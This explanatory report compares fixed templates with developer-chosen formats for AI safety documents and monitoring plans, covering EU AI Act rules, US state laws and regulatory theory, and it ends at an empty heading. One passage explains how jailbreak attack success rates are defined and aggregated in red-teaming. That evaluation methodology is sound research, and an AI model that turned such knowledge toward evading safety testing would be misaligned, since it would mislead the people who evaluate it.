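# Standardised and bespoke formats for AI safety documentation and monitoring plans

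## What safety documents contain and what can be standardised

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) write safety documents that describe what a system can do, how they tested it, which risks they found and how they will monitor it once people use it. Some follow a template, which sets the questions to answer and sometimes the units and order of the answers. Others have a bespoke format, which the developer chooses to suit its own system. The format affects what readers can learn about a system's risks, and perhaps what the developer learns while writing.

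### The documents

When developers release a new model, they issue a model report, also called a model card or system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes it as public documentation of a developer's safety testing, which outside experts can use to check the methods. Businesses considering the model read it too. Documents with these names can differ considerably, though. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards report safety tests on frontier models, while many of Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank content.

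A safety framework is a developer's standing policy, not tied to any one model, on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what it does when a model reaches them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists what a framework should contain, including the points in development that trigger a quick round of tests, the criteria for calling a risk acceptable, the safeguards for each tier of risk, a forecast of when the company will pass its current highest tier, and the division of responsibility inside the firm. A developer that signs the code must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must notify the EU's AI Office. The developer's staff also need the framework because they have to apply it. The evaluation organisation METR's *Example Safety and Security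 Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, has headings for monitoring after release and for the contents of model reports, so a framework partly governs the other documents.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it before a decision to deploy, for the senior managers, regulator or outside reviewer who will make or check that decision.

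Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must write a technical file for the authorities before selling the system and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's required contents in nine points, from the system's intended purpose to the arrangements for monitoring it in use. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). General-purpose models have a separate form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item by its intended reader. Companies that build on the model receive their items without asking, while the authorities receive theirs on request.

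The technical file includes a monitoring plan, which describes how the provider will collect and review experience from the system's use. The European Union's *Article 72* requires providers to do this so that they can spot any need for corrective or preventive action. The plan's everyday readers are the people who run the monitoring, from the system's launch until its retirement.

### The parts of a monitoring plan

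A usable monitoring plan specifies what the developer measures, where the data come from, how the developer samples them, which values trigger an alert, who is responsible, what happens after an alert, and when somebody reviews the plan itself. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), covers most of these points in a non-binding guide.

AESIA distinguishes data from indicators. A blood-sugar reading of 115 mg/dL from a smart insulin pump is only data. It becomes an indicator when the plan adds an acceptable range (70 to 99 in the guide's example) and the consequence of falling outside it. Deciding what deserves an indicator is harder. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure stays reliable, how people interact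 with it, whether attackers can abuse it, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has on people. Processor load and response time are easy to measure, and a developer can report them at length without anyone monitoring for misuse.

Medical device law provides an older model for data sources. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to draw on serious incidents, records of minor ones, complaints from users and distributors, technical literature and public information about similar devices.

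What the developer can see in those data depends on how it samples them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation per million, and staff read one conversation in 10,000 at random. They will see the problem about once in every ten billion conversations. Sometimes there is also no right answer to compare the output with. If software recommends against promoting an employee, nobody finds out whether the employee would have done well. AESIA suggests a control sample, in which the personnel department evaluates some employees by hand, as it did before, and the provider compares those decisions with the software's.

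Alert thresholds define which measurements trigger a warning. AESIA's examples include an error rate of 3% with a tolerated range of 0% to 10%. The figures are only illustrative, and some are inconsistent. For the same insulin pump, the guide puts normal activity at about 45 predictions a minute in one place and at 90 to 180 in another. Thresholds can also miss a slow decline. If the minimum accuracy is 98%, successive results of 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% trigger no warning, so AESIA wants providers to keep a history of results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that developers should reset thresholds on a schedule, for example monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update.

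The remaining parts cover what people do. For each monitoring task, AESIA asks for its purpose, its frequency, the person in charge and how the result is recorded, along with an incident report drafted in advance. The medical-device regulation requires procedures for starting corrective action and tools for tracing the devices that need it. AI monitoring seems weakest in planning how to respond to problems. At the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues, practitioners said it was often unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly. Review dates matter because a plan that suited the system at launch may not suit it after a change of model, users or purpose.

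### Five things that a rule can fix

A law, code or standard can fix some features of a document and leave others to the developer. The table illustrates this with one fact a reader might want, the rate at which a chatbot gives harmful answers.

| What the rule fixes | An example of such a rule | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| That the document exists | Publish a report with every new model. | Whether to mention harmful answers at all |
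| Its topics | Include a section on harmful answers. | What to put there, and in how much detail |
| Its exact questions | Give the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer, the number of prompts and the method of judging. | The prompts, the definition of harm and the judge |
| Its measures and test methods | Send each prompt in a named set once, at stated settings, and score the answers with a named judge. | Which further tests to run, and how to interpret the result |
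| Its file format | Enter the rate in a named field of a machine-readable file. | Everything else, unless another rule fixes it |

Even the requirement to have a document is worth standardising. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

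Annex IV lists the monitoring plan as a topic for the EU's technical file. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks that topic into questions a provider can answer well or badly: how the plan detects a drop in performance, how its results trigger corrective action, and how user feedback enters the evaluation. STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues apply to model reports, does the same for tests of chemical and biological risk. Its 28 criteria include whether the report gives the number of test items and whether it includes an example question.

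Two developers can answer the same question and still produce numbers that aren't comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to draw out bad behaviour that a judge counts as successful. They say two such rates can be compared only if both estimate the same underlying quantity and each test validly measures it. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. To define the quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, the conditions of the attack, and how to combine individual results into a rate.

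How developers add up test results can greatly change the rate of harmful answers they report. If each attempt at a prompt has the same independent chance *p* of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, a developer that tries each prompt once will report a rate of about 1%. A developer that tries each prompt 100 times, and counts the prompt if any attempt succeeds, will report about 63% for the same system. Both figures are accurate, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks testers to state whether they are counting successful attempts or prompts with at least one success.

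A rule could end the confusion by fixing the method. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that some benchmarks already use a single fixed judge to make results comparable. But a fixed method would fit some cases less well, because people in different languages and cultures judge the same content differently and because harms differ. Instructions for a weapon, for example, may have to be correct before they help anyone, whereas a harassing message does its damage as soon as the system writes it. Annex IV is a compromise that lets the provider choose its own performance metrics but requires it to describe why they are appropriate for the system.

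File format can be standardised separately from content. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to move from prose towards machine-readable content, so that software can help with risk management. Software can quickly collect harmful-answer rates from a common field, but those rates may rest on different definitions of harm. Standardisation is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which features a rule fixes. For example, a monitoring plan can have fixed questions but use measures the developer designs, or have a fixed file format but little fixed content.

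### What it means to surface a risk

A document surfaces a real risk when someone who can act on the risk learns of it by reading or writing the document. Five tests make it easier to check whether a document meets this definition.

- Completeness is the share of required items that the document actually reports.
- Specificity is how far a statement is tied to this system or company and would be false or pointless for another. "We monitor for misuse" fits any developer and is boilerplate. "The filter misses about a third of requests written in Tagalog" fits one.
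- Comparability is whether two documents report the same thing in the same way, so that a reader can set them side by side.
- Discovery happens when writing the document makes the author notice a risk that the company had missed.
- Use happens when a reader acts on what the document contains: delays a release, changes a setting, asks a question, declines to buy.

Meeting one criterion is weak evidence that a document meets the others. A document can be complete with boilerplate in every box. Results can also be comparable but uninformative, as in a virology test discussed by Reed and colleagues. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers ran their harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Readers could compare the two 59%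 scores but could not see from them that o3 had improved in a dangerous skill.

A finished report rarely shows whether writing it helped developers discover a risk. A researcher who counts the items in a hundred model reports cannot tell which risks the developers already knew about and which they found because they had to fill in a form. That takes evidence about the authors, ideally from an experiment that gives similar authors different formats. Showing that reports are used takes evidence about readers, since even a precise, complete and candid report may have none. The tests of a format can also conflict, because a compulsory measure makes reports easier to compare but may leave less room for facts peculiar to one system. Even solid evidence that templates make reports more complete therefore does not show whether anyone noticed or averted a danger.

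### The case for each approach

Supporters of templates argue that bespoke formats mainly serve the developer, who decides what readers will find. A developer that picks its own headings can leave out a test that went badly, and readers will not miss a section they never expected. If a template includes a question about the test, the omission leaves a visible blank that a regulator or journalist can ask about. Honest developers also forget things, especially in the days before a launch, and a good list of questions helps them learn from other companies' failures before having their own. Common measures let readers compare two models, or a model with its predecessor, and see which is out of line. A regulator with a small staff can review many documents if the same fact is always in the same place. A start-up without a safety team gets a minimum standard that it could not have drafted itself.

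The case for free formats is that a template covers only the risks its drafters thought of. AI systems change quickly, so a template may have no box for the gravest risk of a new one. A developer with a blank page has to work out how its particular system could hurt people and defend what it puts first, whereas a developer with sixty boxes to fill can answer each one truthfully without ever considering that question. Forms also tend to give trivial and grave risks the same space, and they let companies know in advance which numbers outsiders will look at, so companies work on improving those numbers. Monitoring in particular depends on how a system is used, since the warning signs for an insulin pump do not apply to hiring software. The European Union's legislators gave a related reason when they replaced a binding template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one: they wanted providers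 to be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. A developer that does not understand its own system will also find it much harder to hide this in an argument it has to write itself than in a completed form.

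## What AI laws and codes currently fix and leave open

The EU's AI Act originally called for a single binding template for the monitoring plans of all high-risk systems. Article 72(3) required the European Commission to issue it by 2 February 2026, along with a list of the elements every plan had to contain. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, removed that requirement. The Commission must now publish guidance by 2 September 2027 that includes a template providers do not have to use.

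### The EU's reversal on monitoring plans

The monitoring plan is still compulsory and still belongs in the technical file, but the legislators gave up the power to set the questions it must answer. The EU's amended Article 72 requires a provider's monitoring to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so that the provider can tell whether the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems. The article does not require a provider to write down an alert threshold, a sampling method or the name of the person in charge, all of which a binding list of elements could have required.

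The main reason given in Recital 41 of the new regulation is that the EU should set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. The recital presents room for tailored monitoring as an additional benefit.

Industry had asked for the change a year earlier. In its *Digital simplification package* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, argued that a uniform template would limit providers' ability to fit their plans to their own systems and risks. The association also objected to the Commission adopting the template as an implementing act. It said this type of secondary legislation leaves companies little chance to contribute, so the template might not work in practice. When the Commission proposed non-binding guidance instead, DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it in *AI omnibus* (2026) as a step in the right direction.

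The argument about tailoring is plausible, but it depends on what the template would have contained. A template that prescribed one error rate for every system would have been harmful, but one that asked each provider to choose and defend a threshold would have left plenty of room for differences between systems. The argument about procedure is a weaker case for the new arrangement. The Commission must now take account of the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, but companies have no formal role, though they can disregard the result if they dislike it.

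Nobody seems to have tested either argument. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) without an impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options that could meaningfully be compared. A staff working document discussed the reasons and the expected savings, which the Commission put at €297 million to €433 million for the whole package. But the Commission could have compared two policy options, a binding template and a voluntary one, for example by asking some providers to draft plans with a trial form and others without one.

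The package's critics focused on issues other than the monitoring template. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations, makes six recommendations, on sensitive data, registration, privileges for smaller companies, AI literacy, enforcement and delays. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil-society organisations, urged the European Parliament to reject the regulation, but its summary of the main outcomes does not mention the template. The paper's general complaint, that greater reliance on future standards and guidance makes the Act harder to scrutinise and enforce, does apply to the template. The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported simplification as long as it did not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

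Legislators had little time to look closely at the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and the responsible parliamentary committees adopted their report five days later. The Council and Parliament reached agreement on 7 May. Even DIGITALEUROPE complained about the pace and wanted a separate, quick law to postpone the high-risk rules, so that legislators could examine the other changes properly.

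The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), an explanatory note on a draft of the regulation, records that the Council moved the deadline for the guidance from 2 December to 2 September 2027. The first high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027, so under the previous draft the template could have arrived on the day providers needed a finished plan. The new date leaves three months between the template and the duties, which is still short. The original Act allowed six, and DIGITALEUROPE says companies typically need at least twelve to work a new technical standard into their products and processes. Many providers will probably design their monitoring before they see the Commission's suggestions.

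### When the monitoring duty begins

Sources disagree about when providers must start monitoring. The 2026 regulation postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and contain most of the duties for them. Article 72, on monitoring, and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, are in Chapter IX, which applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a regulation database, therefore treats both articles as applying from that day to AI in products such as medical devices. It describes the monitoring duty as brought forward, because the original Act had deferred the obligations for these products until August 2027.

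The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, supports a different conclusion. Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Until it applies, no system counts as high-risk, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that classification apply to no one. The slides use Article 86, on the right to an explanation, as their example, and they describe the proposal rather than the final law. But the final law kept the same structure, so the reasoning should also hold for Articles 72 and 73. This reading is more convincing, and the table follows it.

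| Type of system | When Article 72 takes practical effect |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028; Digital Policy Alert gives 2 August 2026 |
| AI in vehicles and aircraft (Annex I, Section B) | Article 72 does not apply directly; product-specific law governs |
| AI in machinery (moved to Section B in 2026) | Article 72 does not apply directly; the Commission must write equivalent duties into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

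High-risk systems that reach the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly. But providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. EDRi points out that this rewards companies for launching early. Some of the oldest systems in use may therefore have no monitoring plan.

### Where the EU kept or added forms

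Legislators dropped the binding monitoring template but did not abandon fixed formats in general. In the same regulation, they extended the use of one form, kept another and cut two questions from a third.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act normally fixes the technical file's topics and some of its questions, but not its layout. For example, a provider has to describe the foreseeable unintended outcomes of its system, the changes it makes over the system's life and the technical standards it applied. Small and medium-sized firms could already supply this information in a simplified manner, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million, now can too. Under the new wording of Article 11, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that chooses this route must use the Commission's simplified form, and the bodies that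 certify products must accept it.

So the smallest companies may end up with the most standardised files, which makes sense if their main problem is not knowing what to write. BEUC and EDRi both object that a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its product, since a mid-sized firm can sell software that decides on credit or job applications for very large numbers of people. But they are objecting to less thorough documentation, and a fixed form can still be thorough. Whether this one is will depend largely on which of Annex IV's questions the short version keeps.

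Legislators kept the questionnaire on fundamental rights. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some companies must assess how the system could affect people's rights, and the AI Office must provide a template. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish both the separate assessment and its template because companies already assess risks to personal data under privacy law. The final text keeps both but lets organisations refer to or copy from the data protection assessment where it already covers the point. EDRi accepts this where the overlap is real, but worries that some organisations will simply cite the older document and never consider harms unrelated to personal data, such as those that come from automating a decision.

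The third case shows how much a single field can matter. Providers can exempt an AI system in a high-risk area from the high-risk rules if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. The Act required them to register each exempted system in a public database. DIGITALEUROPE called this duty confusing and burdensome, and the Commission proposed to delete it. BEUC replied that without registration nobody could see how often companies exempted themselves, in which sectors or countries, or whether a pattern of abuse was emerging. Legislators kept the register but removed the fields for the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the system is on sale. The public can still count the exemptions. An authority that wants to know why a provider saw no significant risk must now request the internal assessment, which the public has no right to do.

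Incident reports have tighter rules than monitoring plans. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The Commission published a draft reporting form for consultation in September 2025. The case for a common form is stronger for incident reports than for plans, because authorities need to notice when several providers report similar failures, and they have to act quickly. The form covers only events that meet the legal definition of a serious incident, so a provider that sees a troubling trend without serious harm has no duty to fill it in. Whether anyone notices such a trend depends on the monitoring plan.

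### The code for general-purpose models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show how they meet the Act's binding duties. Its Model Documentation Form covers facts that most developers can state briefly, including the model's size, release date, input and output types, licence, the origin of its training data and the resources used in training. For some items the form also fixes the unit, so developers report training computation as a number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and energy in megawatt-hours.

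The code prescribes the safety framework and the model report less closely, and it requires them only from developers of the most advanced models. It lists what each must cover but leaves the order, the length and most of the measures to the developer. The model report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These questions are fixed but have no standard answers, and a company can't easily answer the second with boilerplate because it has to say what would prove it wrong. The code is more exact about test evidence, requiring at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant test. Random sampling makes it harder for the developer to show only flattering examples, although the developer still chooses the test.

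This division seems sensible because a count of floating-point operations means much the same for any model, whereas an argument that a model is safe depends on that model's abilities, safeguards and users. The weakness is that bespoke safety arguments are hard to compare, and they may be the documents readers most want to compare.

The 2026 regulation slightly reduced the code's potential force. The original Act let the Commission give such a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. Legislators removed that power in the same recital that dealt with the monitoring template, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval.

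### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, also separates a standing framework from reports on individual models, but its requirements are looser than the code's. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, incident response, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law does not define a good threshold, but it requires developers to follow their published frameworks, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

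That gives the developer's own words legal weight. The attorney general can enforce a specific promise, but a cautious legal department may therefore prefer a vague one. The ten topics help prevent developers from leaving out a subject but do little to prevent them from discussing it only in general terms.

For each new model, the developer must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law specifies some of the content but not the format, so developers can put all this in an existing system card. They may redact text to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

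SB 53 is most precise about incidents. A report to the state's Office of Emergency Services must include the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, which may make it easier for developers to be candid.

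Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety framework and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. These duties start in January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The two laws require much the same framework, so a developer can probably write one document for both, and the required topics may become a national norm without a federal template.

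### A voluntary questionnaire and a compulsory list

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025, the OECD launched a standard questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. Its seven sections cover risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, ways of marking AI-generated content, safety research, and wider human interests. Organisations have no legal duty to respond, but the OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare what companies wrote under the same headings.

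Most of the questions are open-ended, such as how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks. A hospital-software company and the developer of a general chatbot can therefore use the same questionnaire, but either can also answer with a statement of principles. Because the questions are mainly about the organisation, a reader may not learn much about a particular model even from a full set of answers.

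American health regulators went much further in fixing the questions developers must answer. A 2024 rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified electronic health-record software to provide 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply with it, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Doctors and hospitals should be able to find the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, how well it performed in tests, whether anyone validated it on outside data, and how often the developer updates it. Developers had to comply from January 2025, but the rule does not specify which measures they must use.

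HTI-1 is the closest American counterpart to a compulsory model card, but in December 2025 the office proposed dropping the list in a further rule, HTI-5, whose full title calls its contents deregulatory actions. The timing resembles that of the EU's change of course, although the EU abandoned its monitoring template before any provider had used it. American developers had worked with the list for almost a year, so the office could in principle study whether clinicians read the 31 facts and whether the facts changed any decision.

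The table applies the five things that a rule can fix to each regime.

| Regime | Must the document exist? | Topics | Exact questions | Measures and methods | File format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring plan | Yes, for high-risk systems | In broad terms | No; voluntary template due by September 2027 | No | No |
| EU technical file | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | Some | No; the provider explains its choice | Only a simplified form for smaller firms that choose it |
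| EU incident report | Yes, after a serious incident | Yes | In a draft form | No | In a draft form |
| EU code: Model Documentation Form | For signatories | Yes | Yes | Units for some items | The code supplies a form |
| EU code: framework and model report | For signatories with the most advanced models | Yes | Some | Few | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes; the framework only for large developers | Yes | A few facts about each model and incident | No | No |
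| New York RAISE Act | Yes, for large developers from 2027 | Yes | Few | No | No |
| G7 Hiroshima questionnaire | No | Yes | Yes, mostly open ones | No | Common questionnaire |
| US HTI-1 | Yes, for predictive tools supplied with certified software; proposal to drop it in December 2025 | Yes | 31 facts | No | No |

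## What theory predicts about templates and free formats

The choice between fixing requirements and leaving them open is older than these laws and codes. Economists and legal scholars have studied it in settings including sales talk, teachers' pay, toxic waste and food inspection. They favour different formats, mainly because they make different assumptions about what readers know and what companies want.

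### Silence as bad news

One argument for letting developers choose what to publish is that readers can penalise them for withholding information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed this argument for sellers who know more than their customers. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Sellers therefore disclose one after another, which economists call unravelling.

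Suppose five developers run the same safety test, and their models fail on 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of prompts. If none of them publishes, a reader who knows this range will assume 3% for each, so the developer at 1% gains by publishing. The average among the other four is then 3.5%, so the developer at 2% publishes too, and the same reasoning applies at 3% and 4%. Only the worst developer stays silent, and readers can work out its result, so all five results become known without a law requiring publication.

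This requires that developers cannot lie, that publishing costs little, and that readers know every developer has a result. It can fail if only the last assumption is dropped. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each failure rate, but only one of each pair has run the test, and readers can't tell which. The tested developers at 4% and 5% can stay silent, and readers can't distinguish them from the five that have no result. The average failure rate of the seven silent developers is about 3.4%, so both look better than they are and have no reason to publish.

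Readers of AI safety documents seldom know which tests a developer ran, so they are usually in this second position. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. The buyer does not know which other charts the salesman could have drawn. A template makes omissions suspicious again, but only for the items it lists. Readers know as little as before about everything else, and they may be less suspicious because a completed form looks thorough.

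People can also stay silent when their audience knows they are withholding something. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) mentions defendants who decline to speak and politicians who don't release their tax returns, though audiences are often sceptical. It suggests that people stay silent when they are unsure what their audience wants. Developers have this problem too, since a model that refuses many requests may reassure a regulator but annoy a customer. Voluntary disclosure can therefore fail even when readers notice what is missing, which strengthens the case for making some questions compulsory.

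### Effort moves to what is measured

Compulsory questions also affect how a company's staff spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only some of its workers' several tasks. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her classes answers to the statewide test to improve her rating.

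In the simplest version of the model, the worker does not mind how a given amount of effort is divided between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all effort away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the customer does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to financial risk.

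If regulators and journalists judge developers by how they fill in the fields of a safety document, staff who are short of time before a launch will put less effort into the unmeasured task of looking for risks that nobody listed.

But the two tasks may help each other. For example, staff who read hundreds of conversations to answer a question about self-harm may notice a different problem on the way. In the more general version of the model, the best reward for the measured task depends on *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is how much harder an extra unit of one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. *C*₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, which lowers the best reward, and negative when they complement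 each other, which raises it.

The case for weak incentives also assumes that workers will do some unmeasured work without a reward, because they enjoy it up to a point. A free format therefore protects the search for unlisted risks only in companies that would search anyway. A careless developer using a free format can neglect both listed and unlisted risks. So this objection to templates applies best to conscientious developers, who are probably the ones regulators worry about least.

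Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is for the employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A developer could similarly have one team complete the template and a second team look for what the template leaves out. Nobody would judge the second team's work by the template.

### When it pays to specify in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a legal command whose content is settled before people act, and a standard as one whose content an authority settles afterwards. For example, a list of substances that nobody may release into the water is a rule, while a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances is a standard. By this definition, a detailed template is a rule, and a duty to describe all significant risks is a standard, because the developer learns only later whether its description was good enough.

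Rules cost more to write, but companies and authorities can apply them more cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that drafters spend €400,000 working out a good question about sampling, and that it saves €2,000 each time a provider writes a monitoring plan and an authority reviews it. The question recovers its cost after 200 plans, but never will if only three systems have the problem. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) makes the same comparison between waste from dry cleaners, which are numerous and similar, and chemicals that hardly anyone uses. On this reasoning, a template suits hiring software better than the peculiarities of a single frontier model.

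Kaplow rejects the assumption that rules are cruder than standards. Tax codes make far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay. Governments also often revise tax and environmental rules, so rules need not be slow to change. The speed of AI development is therefore a reason to fund regular revisions of a template, and it is a decisive objection to using one only if nobody will fund them. A long rule need not burden everyone either. Most drivers ignore the rules on routes for hazardous goods, and those who regularly carry such goods learn them. A template could work the same way if it used conditional questions instead of requiring every developer to answer every item.

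Precise rules can be easier to evade, as with taxes. Where people report on themselves, precise rules can also lead them to gather information only to decide how best to report, and not how to behave better. In comparing costs, Kaplow assumes that drafters can discover the right content if they spend enough. That assumption fails for failures that nobody has yet imagined, which drafters can't find by commissioning a study, as they could to learn which chemicals are toxic.

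### Planning for risks that only the company understands

A regulator that doesn't know which risks matter can still require companies to look for them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare this approach with prescribing a technology and with setting limits on results. They argue that requiring companies to plan makes most sense when the companies are too varied to all use the same technology and the results are too hard for the government to measure.

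Food safety is one of their examples. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not detect microbes, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. Department of Agriculture rules from 1996 require each plant to identify the hazards at every stage, choose points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and decide what to do if a reading exceeds the limit. This closely resembles a monitoring plan for AI, since the questions are fixed and the company supplies the answers.

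In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to AI because AI systems differ so much in purpose, design, training data and possible harm. They accept uniform tests for narrow uses, such as a car's braking system, but not for AI as a whole. Their proposal still includes standardised documentation of a system's uses, goals and possible failures. It therefore supports compulsory questions with system-specific answers, and gives little support to documents with no set format.

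Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning leads companies to discover things. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But these were self-reports, and some facilities might have acted without the law.

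Companies may also prefer not to look for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving through planning, which makes planning worth up to $100,000 to it. If planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm will avoid planning if it can. If the law requires it to plan, it can still leave the hazard out. An inspector is least likely to detect the omission of hazards that only the firm's own experts would notice. The unravelling argument has the same weakness, since a reader has to suspect that something is missing before holding the company's silence against it.

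Early experience with food-safety plans was discouraging. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited fish processors once a year, and on about half of the visits the product line it had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still violated them. Meat plants had permanent inspectors, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Staff at the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans.

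Later results were better. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that associate planning laws with lower toxic air pollution and food-safety plans with fewer illnesses. But in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think the benefits of such strategies are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the main form of environmental protection. Planning duties probably help, but a regulator needs staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

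Deciding how exact the questions should be is difficult. The Massachusetts law requires firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies, a word that an inspector will struggle to enforce. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is much more exact and lists eight matters that operating instructions must cover, from first start-up to equipment inspections. The FDA combines a general binding rule with detailed voluntary guidance, much as the EU now intends for monitoring plans. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as binding. If so, the EU's voluntary template could restrict providers more than its legal status suggests.

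### Compliance as display

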